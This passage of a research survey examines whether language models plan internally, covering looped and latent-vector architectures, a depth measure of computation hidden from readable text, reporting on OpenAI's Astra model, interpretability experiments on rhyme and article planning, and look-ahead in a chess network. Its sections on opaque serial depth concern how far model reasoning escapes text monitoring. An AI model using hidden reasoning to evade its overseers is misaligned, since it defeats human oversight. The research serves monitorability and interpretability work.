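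Later models came much closer to classical planners. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested three language models and LAMA on 360 tasks from eight planning domains, written in the formal language that planners use. LAMA is a classical planner whose first version won an international competition in 2008. GPT-5 and LAMA each solved a little over 200 tasks. When meaningless symbols replaced all the names, GPT-5 still solved about 150, a far smaller drop than o1-preview had shown. The change didn't affect LAMA, which also needs only an ordinary processor.

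### Higher scores with the same layers

Written reasoning can extend the range of puzzles a model can solve without a change to its architecture. DeepSeek-R1 has the same layers as DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek made it by training V3's base version further, mainly with reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single model whose written reasoning users can switch on or off. Apple's team compared R1 with V3, and Claude with and without reasoning, and found that in both cases reasoning extended the range of puzzles solved. OpenAI has not published the architecture of o1 or GPT-5, so a new component may have helped them, but one isn't needed to explain their improvement.

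Token-by-token output or a fixed number of layers therefore doesn't imply that such systems can't solve planning problems. The systems that failed and the ones that succeeded had both features, but they differed in how much text they wrote and what training had taught them to do with it. The results have no bearing on what a model can plan within a single forward pass, which is what proofs about bounded depth describe.

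Kambhampati's group regards o1 as a different kind of system from earlier language models and calls it a large reasoning model. The distinction is reasonable, since o1 is trained and used differently, and it lets the group's earlier findings about models that answer directly stand. But it doesn't support the argument that architecture limits planning, because a reasoning model still applies the same number of layers to every token.

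What the written steps contribute is also uncertain. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to solve mazes after writing out a search. Networks trained on search traces from other mazes did about as well as those trained on correct traces. So a model can benefit from writing what looks like a search before its answer, even if it doesn't use the text as one. The theorems show what is possible if each token carries a needed result, but not that a trained model uses its tokens this way.

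### Running the same layers again

Developers can also lengthen the computation between tokens by giving a model recurrent depth, which makes it a looped transformer. *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives a small example with four layers, of which the second and third run three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4.

The vectors pass through eight layers, as in an ordinary eight-layer transformer, but the network stores the weights of only four and reuses them. The additional passes let it do more computation without increasing how much knowledge it can store.

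Repeating layers lets a network use its knowledge in a different order. If the network retrieves "Stoker" in layer 30 but the link to Ireland is stored only in layer 20, it can use that link when layer 20 runs again, without first writing the name.

Geiping and colleagues (2025) built the best-known example, Huginn, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters and eight distinct layers. Two run once at the start, four form the loop, and two run once at the end, so r loops give a depth of

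2 + 4r + 2 layers.

During training, the number of loops varied randomly around an average of 32, which corresponds to 132 layers. Users can choose the number after training, and 64 loops give a depth of 260 layers. On a test of everyday common sense, Huginn improved little after about eight loops, but on school mathematics it kept improving with more. Extra loops seem to affect knowledge and multi-step reasoning differently, as one would expect if they add computing time but not storage.

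Huginn can also stop early, once another loop hardly changes its probabilities for the next token. Kambhampati's argument assumes constant time per token, which doesn't hold for such a model because it can spend longer on a hard token than on an easy one. The number of loops is still limited in practice. According to an AI-written literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, larger looped models have used fewer loops than Huginn, with four in Ouro and two in Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters. The same summary reports that some small looped models became unstable beyond a handful of loops.

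The depth of a looped model also depends on its stored keys and values, the results that later positions read through attention. If each loop keeps its own, information never moves from a late loop at one token to an early loop at the next. Geiping and colleagues also describe a way to save memory in which loops share storage. Suppose there are ten loops and room for five sets of keys and values. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored. When the next token arrives, its loop 1 reads the result of the previous token's loop 6, and the computation can climb from there to loop 6 again:

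token 1, loop 6 → token 2, loop 1 → … → token 2, loop 6 → token 3, loop 1 → …

Each token adds about five loops to the chain, so 1,000 tokens allow a chain of about 5,000. None of the results along the chain have to appear in the text. The loops provide a path from the upper rows of the grid back to the lower ones, which ordinary transformers lack. This path has a drawback, however. In tests of the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B, sharing keys and values between its two passes made the model worse.

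### Passing on vectors instead of words

A model can carry a late result back to the first layer more directly if it doesn't convert the result into a token first. In COCONUT, a method from researchers at Meta (Hao and colleagues, 2024), the model's final activation vector at one position becomes its input at the next. The model takes several of these steps, called continuous thoughts, before returning to ordinary text. Sheffield and colleagues calculate the depth of this computation by multiplying the number of steps by the depth of one forward pass, so 1,000 steps in a row would be 1,000 times as deep as a single pass.

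The vectors can also hold several possibilities at once, which a single token can't. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on logic puzzles in which it had to find a route through a network of statements. The model solved 97% of them with continuous thoughts and 77.5% with written reasoning. They interpret this as a kind of breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several branches open until it can rule some out. On school mathematics, written reasoning did better, solving 42.9% of problems compared with 34.1% for continuous thoughts.

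*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) supports the interpretation with a proof that a two-layer transformer can decide whether one point in a directed graph is reachable from another using D continuous thoughts, where D is the most links needed to get from any point to another it can reach. Each thought holds the set of points reached so far, and each step extends the set by one link. The best known method using written tokens needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of points. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but a model may not learn them in training.

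Full-bandwidth transformers, which Wang, Cai and colleagues introduced in August 2026, still write ordinary tokens. At each position, though, the network blends the embedding of the latest token with the final vector from the previous position. The resulting chain of vectors makes the computation deeper with every token the model writes. In tests on a base model with a billion parameters, this shortened the reasoning on competition mathematics with no loss of accuracy, but the reasoning was no longer shorter after the usual training to follow instructions.

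These designs give up some of the transformer's parallelism in training. *The Specter Of Neuralese* adds that models learn to reason in words from the vast amount of text people have written, but have no similar collection of useful activation vectors to learn from.

### Which intermediate states count as text

The depth of such a model depends on which of its intermediate results we count as readable. The best-documented case is DiffusionGemma, a text-diffusion model that passes its current draft and a vector for each position from one revision of its text to the next. Each vector is an average of the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each token at that position.

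*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives upper bounds on opaque serial depth for texts of 256,000 tokens:

| Model and assumption | Upper bound | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, one token at a time | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes the maximum number of steps. In normal use, the figure is about a third as large.

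To test which assumption is better, the researchers kept only the eight most likely tokens in the vector at each position, or only those with a probability of at least 3%, and evened out the rest. Performance on tests of coding, mathematics and science stayed the same, so the model doesn't seem to need anything in the vectors beyond a few candidate tokens. Most of the candidates above the 3% threshold were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma in its current form. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for models with a different design or those trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

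Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that doesn't depend on such experiments, so that developers can work out a model's depth before training it. Their measure, NLS depth, is the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through a "natural-language-rooted" output. An output qualifies under three conditions. The model's training must have started with material people can understand, including code and images. The set of possible outputs must not have grown beyond that material. Developers must not have changed the model so that it treats its tokens as some other kind of data.

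Ordinary written reasoning meets all three conditions. COCONUT's continuous thoughts fail the second, as do invented tokens with no connection to human language, even though these are as small and discrete as words. Diffusion models that pass on only tokens meet all three conditions at every step. DiffusionGemma does not, because it also passes on vectors, so it counts as deep under this rule regardless of the experimental results. The table gives each design's depth as a multiple of one forward pass.

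| Design | Depth between natural-language outputs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, with or without written reasoning | 1 |
| All layers looped k times, separate keys and values | k |
| Looped, with keys and values shared between loops | Grows with the number of tokens |
| m continuous thoughts in a row | m |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Grows with the number of tokens |
| Diffusion that passes on only tokens | About 1 |
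| DiffusionGemma | Roughly the number of steps, at most 48 |

A program can run more steps in sequence than its calculation requires. Mamba, a recurrent network, passes a hidden state from each token to the next, but an equivalent calculation can work out the states in parallel. The depth of that calculation grows logarithmically with the length of the text, so Mamba is only moderately deeper than a transformer.

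Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the measure. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of long chains of very small calculations, which they consider a flaw in the definition. It also doesn't depend on how the text reads, so a model's NLS depth would stay the same if reinforcement learning turned its written reasoning into gibberish.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Depth became a public issue at the start of September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model used a looping architecture. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report compared the architecture to the design of Geiping and colleagues. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called the reporting confused and said that "the depth of the computation graph" is within a factor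 of two of GPT-4's.

OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, writes that Pachocki and colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping, which would imply that there is some. Pachocki's statement about depth doesn't mention loops and is equally consistent with a model that has more ordinary layers. GPT-4's size is also secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can convert the factor of two into a number of layers. Estimates of three or four loops, or of 180 layers, are guesses.

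If the statement is accurate, Astra is much closer to an ordinary transformer than to a model that thinks in vectors for hundreds of steps. Sheffield and colleagues point out that doubling the depth would still be a big change by recent standards. OpenAI's previous models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so the increase could be two- or threefold. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers double the length of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. By that estimate, twice as many layers would make those tasks about six times as long. The post presents the estimate as uncertain and predicts that repeated layers will help less than new ones.

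The statement describes Astra as OpenAI now runs it. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the NLS paper, asked whether OpenAI could later raise the number of loops with little or no retraining. Huginn shows that a model can be built to allow this, but it is not known whether Astra was.

Another objection is that Astra's depth could grow with the length of the text, even though each token gets only a few loops, if the loops share keys and values in the way that Geiping and colleagues describe. Sheffield and colleagues agree that this design would have very high NLS depth. Pachocki didn't say whether his figure refers to a single token or a whole answer. On the natural reading, a model with this design would be far outside the factor of two, so his statement seems to rule it out, but OpenAI has not defined the term. There is no public evidence that Astra shares keys and values.

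The critic who raised this objection also tried to test it with their own benchmark, LatentMathBench. The model gets a long random series of small calculations on a few variables, such as b = b − d, and must give the final value of one of them without any written reasoning. Astra handled series about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, and about seven times as long as GPT-4, judging by the length at which each model succeeded half the time. The critic then found that Astra could sometimes use statistical tricks to predict the result without doing every step. New versions of the benchmark used either only swaps or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. On these, all models scored lower and Astra's lead shrank to a factor of about three.

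One person ran this test, and it doesn't include a comparison with Anthropic's newest models because their safeguards blocked the requests. That person concedes that the lead doesn't prove anything about the architecture. Training could explain the lead, and so could a modest increase in depth, because a network can combine swaps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, instead of following them one by one. Merrill and Sabharwal fitted a line for lists of rearrangements, and on that line a list three times as long needs only about eight more layers.

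## Planning inside language models

LatentMathBench measures how far a model gets without writing, but its scores don't show how the network reached its answer. To find out whether it planned, experimenters have to intervene on its activations. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 with rhymes, articles and short programs. Most found some planning, but they disagree about how much occurs in open models.

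### How researchers find and alter features

Individual units in a network are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce what the feedforward part of a layer does. It has far more units than the original, but only a few are active at once. The transcoder takes the layer's input h and computes a list of numbers z = f(E · h + a), where f replaces negative numbers with zero. It then computes an output D · z + b, which should match the layer's own. E, D, a and b are learned during training. Each entry of z is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. To alter a feature, they change its entry, which turns z into z′, and add D · (z′ − z) to the layer's output while the model runs. Setting the entry to zero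 removes the feature, and increasing it strengthens the feature.

### A couplet about a rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the full account of the rhyming experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected it to choose "rabbit" only at the end of the line, where the sound of "grab it" and the mention of a carrot would both favour that word.

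To check, they worked backwards from "rabbit" through the features that had contributed to it. An important group was active at the line break, before the model had written "His". Features for the sound at the end of the first line had activated features for two rhyming words, "rabbit" and "habit". Attention lets later positions use information from the line break, and the "rabbit" features there made "rabbit" more likely as the last word.

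This kind of tracing yields only a hypothesis, because it uses a simplified stand-in for the network, made of 30 million features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This affected the last word only when done at the line break.

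The middle of the line also depended on the plan. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led the model to write "like". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model dropped the comparison and chose words that suit "habit". This change is the evidence for backward planning, since "like a starving" would be a strange way to lead up to "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new ending rhymes with "light", so an injected word can override the rhyme. One line they list as a success ends in "hare",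 which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal more than the exact word.

The injections show that whatever word is active at the line break largely controls the line. It is less certain how often the model activates a word there by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model did not plan or their set of features did not include the planned word. They also warn that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. They offer the case as proof that such a mechanism exists in this model. Maar and colleagues add that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because Haiku is a closed model.

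### "An" before "accountant"

Researchers can run larger, repeatable experiments of this kind on open models. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, using 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected noun takes "an" in 105 of them. For each article, they measured recall, which is how often the model chose that article when it was needed.

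All the models had recall above 80% for "a". For "an", the two smallest models scored zero because they always wrote "a". Recall for "an" rose with size through the 4B and 8B models, and only the 14B model exceeded 80%.

In a similar test with numbers, if four of five dogs go away, the model should continue "Now there" with "is", because one dog remains. The 8B and 14B models always got this right, while smaller ones mostly wrote "are". The small models could do the subtraction, since they went on to write "there are 1 dog". When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, but the 14B and 32B models often changed the number to match the verb. In the larger models, agreement with a word already in the text seems to affect the output more than the original plan does.

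Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that were active at "is" and represented the upcoming noun. Where a model had correctly chosen "an", they set these features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. Where it had wrongly chosen "a", they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention made much difference when the right article was "a", probably because a model that writes "a" by default can get those cases right without planning.

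Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" feature selects the article by directly raising the probability of "an". A slight direct push would be enough if some other mechanism made both articles likely after "is". They altered the noun's features again but held all other features fixed, which left only the direct effect. Removing the noun's features now did much less damage, and boosting them made the answer worse as often as better. Most of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as ones that promote "an" in general, which means the model represents the noun first and uses it to select the article in a further step.

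The mid-sized models seem to have this mechanism but use it unreliably. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer features for the noun were active than when they wrote the correct article. The 14B model had many of these features active in both cases.

The mechanism extends beyond English articles. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and the right one depends on the noun. In a test with ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the best. Results were poorer for Spanish "el" and "la". Recall for "la" never passed 60%, and few features for the noun were active, perhaps because these models are weaker in Spanish.

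### Rhymes in open models

Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning on this task. They gave the models 985 first lines on topics from first love to the weather. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time and a matching vowel about 80%.

The larger models relied on a mechanism that acts late in the second line, which they began with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line end made the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound were active. This brought the sound forward, and a rhyming word followed. When the researchers strengthened the line-end features too soon, most models rhymed more than two words early, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

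To test for planning, researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different rhyme. This steering made the 8B and 14B models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. It also changed the words in the middle of the next line more than random variation would explain, but these words did not prepare for the new rhyme. With the steering on, the model was as likely to reach the new rhyme from the middle of its original line as from the middle of the new one.

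Maar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a simpler method. They averaged a model's activations at the last word of 85 first lines that rhyme with, for example, "pain", and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". Adding 1.5 times this difference at the last word of a new line steered the model from the second rhyme to the first. In another example, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Except for those worst at rhyming, the 23 models they tested produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering.

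Maar and colleagues then tested for backward planning by removing the first line and having the model supply the last word again. Every model produced the intended rhyme again more often than chance, and the rates were similar for lines written under steering.

This difference in procedure probably explains much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt because their steering acts on it. The steering pushes the model strongly towards the new rhyme, so the model may find a rhyming word whatever the rest of the line contains, and slight preparation would not show. When the first line is removed, only the second line can indicate the rhyme, but a model passes this version of the test if its lines lean even slightly towards the rhyme.

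The two groups may also have observed much the same mechanism. Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads in Gemma2 9B (components that each make one set of comparisons between positions) that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but mostly affect the output near the end of the second line. In four couplets, copying only these heads' results from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that in a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". So a model may store its rhyme early and prepare only the last few words for it.

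### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In Haiku, the planned word was active at the line break. A model could instead store information about the rhyme at the last word of the first line and look it up when needed. *Where's the Plan?* compared these two positions, the line break and the last word, in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The experiment replaced activations from a couplet whose first line ends in "fright" with those from one whose first line ends in "fear", and counted how often the model's rhyme changed to match "fear".

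In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the early-layer activation at the last word changed the rhyme, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. At the same depth, replacing the activation at the line break began to work, and at layer 33 it changed the rhyme 63% of the time. The rhyme information had therefore moved from the last word to the line break. Later positions can use a result only in higher layers, so they had fewer than half of the model's 62 layers left to use this information.

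None of the other models did this. Swapping the activations at the line break produced the new rhyme in at most 7% of cases, even when all layers were swapped at once. The same swap at the last word succeeded 76% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 75% in Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B, so size alone does not explain the difference. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. *Where's the Plan?* did not cover Gemma-2-9B.

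Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 of Gemma-3-27B carry most of the information about the rhyme to the line break. Replacing the outputs of up to three of them had almost no effect, but replacing all five changed the rhyme in 46% of cases. A stricter test, which transferred only what the heads had read from the last word, changed it in 57%. These figures come from five pairs of couplets, and the rate for replacing the full activation could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%.

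Where a model holds information about the rhyme does not show whether it plans, because a model that leaves that information at "fright" could still write the second line to lead up to the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* could not detect this because it counted only the final rhymes and its prompts already included the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that".

### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the very end, so the researchers classified the line as improvised. Their definition makes this result more likely, because it requires planning to involve features that promote one particular later word. A model that had stored only the sound of its rhyme might not qualify as planning. They also require the very next token to change, but a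 line that leads up to "habit" could begin with "A" for other reasons. The model is very small, and the result comes from a single poem.

They then examined 60 short programming tasks that the same model solves. By their criteria, it planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the others didn't clearly fit either label. In one task, the program has to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. The model began by writing "digits" because it was about to call a sorting function on that list. When the researchers suppressed the features for "sort", it opened with a different line, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests. The goal is only a few tokens away, as with "accountant" after "an", but here the program's correctness depends on the plan.

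Another of their examples is less convincing. The task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and they report that the model was planning for the "2" in this formula at the word "find" in the prompt, about 160 tokens before it began the formula. But the model can't use later tokens when it processes "find", and the text up to there says only to write a function to find something. A feature at "find" therefore can't represent the formula for a number that the prompt mentions only later. Suppressing the feature did change the answer, but a disturbance so early in the text could do that even if there were no plan to remove.

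The table compares the experiments on couplets. The last column gives each study's own verdict.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Test of the words before the rhyme | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a word at the line break | Does the line change to suit the new word? | Forward and backward planning |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for a sound at the end of the first line | Does the new line favour the new rhyme while the first line is visible? | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
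| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Average activation at the last word or line break | Does the line favour its rhyme without the first line? | Both, in all models |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Whole activation at the last word or line break | None | Active planning site at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for a particular later word | Do the next word and a later one change? | Improvisation |

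The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In nearly every model that rhymes well, researchers can change the next line's rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line. The rest of the next line then adapts to the new rhyme to varying degrees, and the studies differ in how much adaptation they count as planning. The difference between Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B is harder to explain this way, because the same test gave opposite results for the two models. *Where's the Plan?* leaves open whether the difference comes from the models' design or their training.

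### Keeping several possibilities open

LeCun's notion of planning also requires a system to compare alternatives. Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, and when researchers suppressed one, it used the other. This shows that a model can hold two candidate endings at once, but not that Haiku worked out a line for each and chose the better one.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked for such alternatives on a larger scale, using artificial grammars, path-finding tasks and ordinary text. They compressed the activations for each prompt into one of a limited number of codes, did the same for the text that followed, and measured how closely the two were related. The measure is mutual information,

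I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. Suppose there are two equally common codes for prompts, and each always goes with its own code for the continuation. Then the mutual information is log 2, or one bit. If the codes are unrelated, it is zero.

The models' look-ahead depended on the task. When a task required looking far ahead, the activations before the first output token contained information about tokens well beyond the next one. In text with mainly local structure, that information was mostly about tokens near the next one. Training the models to predict several future tokens at once increased their look-ahead only modestly. The activations also contained information about correct answers that the models did not go on to write, and how much they contained depended on the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model.

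This is consistent with the model considering several continuations, but nobody intervened to test whether the information about the unused answers affected its choice. Like a probe, the measure picks up any statistical connection. The researchers use it only to compare settings, not to measure planning directly.

### What training built the mechanisms for

Haiku's rhyme planning might come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But base models, which have not had that training, can also plan for one word. The base versions of Qwen3 with at least 1.7 billion parameters chose "an" correctly more often than the tuned versions, although Hanna and Ameisen found that the base versions were worse at choosing "is" when one animal remained. When Maar and colleagues steered base models towards a different answer to a question, the article changed to match. The effect was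 stronger in tuned models.

Nainani and colleagues also found planning in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, but it did worse than the tuned version. It solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. They infer that tuning improves the choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan. The tasks that involved planning may also be harder.

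Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-token training puts little pressure on a network to plan well. If the network fails to predict "an", the training text still supplies the right article, and the mistake affects the loss on only one token. Reinforcement learning could add pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes, but none of these studies tested that prediction.

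Even when an early activation helps with later words, the network may not have computed it for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under pre-caching, the network does work at one position that doesn't help with the next token but will help with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, it computes only what helps with the next token, and the same results happen to be useful at later positions.

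They tested this by changing the training. Let ℓₜ be the loss on the token that the network predicts at position t. Because later positions read from position t, ordinary training adjusts the processing there to lower

ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + ℓₜ₊₂ + …

Myopic training instead adjusts the computation at position t to lower only ℓₜ, the prediction loss at that position. Later positions can still use information from earlier ones, but training no longer adjusts the earlier computations to help later predictions. A network that relies on pre-caching should therefore predict noticeably worse after myopic training.

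Wu and colleagues found clear evidence of pre-caching on an artificial task designed to require computation in advance. On ordinary text, myopic training reduced performance only slightly, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The reduction was greater in larger models, however, so they seem to do more computation for later tokens.

The breadcrumbs hypothesis is compatible with planning. Before a model writes "an accountant", representing the noun helps it predict "an", the next token, so even myopic training could produce that representation. The experiments on articles therefore demonstrate planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, but they aren't evidence against the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

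Rhymes are harder to explain in this way. The features at the line break determined a word several tokens away, although the next token, "His", would suit "rabbit" and "habit" equally well. In Gemma-3-27B, three of the five heads that carry the rhyme to the line break attend almost exclusively to the last word of the first line, although the sound of "fright" can hardly help the model predict the next word, "and". These two findings are the best evidence of pre-caching in ordinary language models.

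These experiments don't completely rule out breadcrumbs, because a planned ending can also affect how a line begins. When "green" was injected, for example, the line about the moon began with "Upon" instead of "Illuminating". A decisive test would be to train a model myopically on the same text and check whether it still stored its rhymes at the line break.

### From a word to a line

These experiments give causal evidence only for short plans. "Accountant" comes one token after "an", and in the couplets of *Where's the Plan?*, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. On ordinary text, probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guesses based on how common each token is. The models seem to store information about a word that far ahead when a task such as rhyming requires it. Otherwise, they seem not to store it in a form that a simple probe can read.

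The model may prepare even fewer than eight tokens of a line. Hanna and Ameisen boosted features for particular rhyme words while the models continued simple stories. Only about 10% of the 14B model's continuations were coherent, contained the word, and led up to it with a suitable phrase such as "had a recurring dream". In a small experiment with more complex questions, Maar and colleagues found signs that Gemma3 27B chose its verb to fit an answer several tokens later.

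Written reasoning may provide a longer example of planning. Hanna and Ameisen point to a case where Haiku planned for an answer and wrote reasoning that led to it. But the answer is a single token, and the model did not have to find a route through many unknown states.

An agent that works on a program for several hours has to choose steps whose results can't yet be known, and revise its plan when those results are bad. None of these experiments tested whether a model keeps such a plan in its activations. It may not need to, because the agent can write its plan down.

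The methods are also better suited to short plans. Few open transcoders exist for large models. Tracing usually starts from a known word, such as "rabbit", but a long-term goal may never appear in the output as a particular word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing backwards from a whole action instead, such as refusing a request, but note that researchers have rarely tried this.

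## Look-ahead in game-playing networks

Games are a good test of whether a network of fixed depth can look ahead, because researchers can work out the best line of play from the rules and so know which later moves to look for in the network's activations. Some chess networks are transformers that use the same layers for every move, much as a language model does for every token. The agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, run their layers repeatedly, so researchers can also use them to study what repetition adds.

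### A move that has not happened yet

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies its policy network without the search. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. Unlike tokens in a language model, every square can attend to all the others.

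In many chess positions, the right move can be found by recognizing a familiar pattern, without look-ahead. To find harder positions, the researchers took 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and kept only those where a much weaker network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

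In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.

For every puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board, for example by removing a pawn. They chose a change that spoiled the best move but hardly affected the weak network's choice. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. They measured the effect using the log odds of the correct first move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

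In layer 10, replacing the activations at the third move's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, even the most influential in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Leela's choice of a knight move therefore depended on information stored at the square where the rook would land two turns later.

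In later layers, the first move's destination became the most important square. An attention head in layer 12 helps move information there from the third move's destination. The researchers set to zero the single attention weight that controls how much the first move's square takes from the third move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, and it generally did far more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads connect squares that a particular kind of piece could move between. Blocking the information that the heads for the relevant piece carry from the third move's square also had a large effect, which suggests that Leela uses these heads to work out what the piece could do from there.

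Finally, a probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights. The accuracy is high partly because the puzzles were selected to have one clear solution that Leela finds. The effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the first move's square.

### Longer lines and forgotten solutions

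*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth. Disturbing the fifth move's square affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied greatly. The same head in layer 12 seems to carry information back from that square. A probe could barely read the seventh move, which Cruz thinks is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

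Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play, so they couldn't say whether Leela compares alternatives, as LeCun's notion of planning requires. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. This is stronger evidence of comparison than the two candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because here the prospects of one line affected the choice between the two. Cruz still can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The head in layer 12 responds to certain arrangements of squares, especially checkmates, wherever they occur in the sequence of moves.

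Later work showed that Leela's look-ahead does not always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. The earlier tests showed similar but somewhat smaller effects on the forgotten puzzles, and a probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

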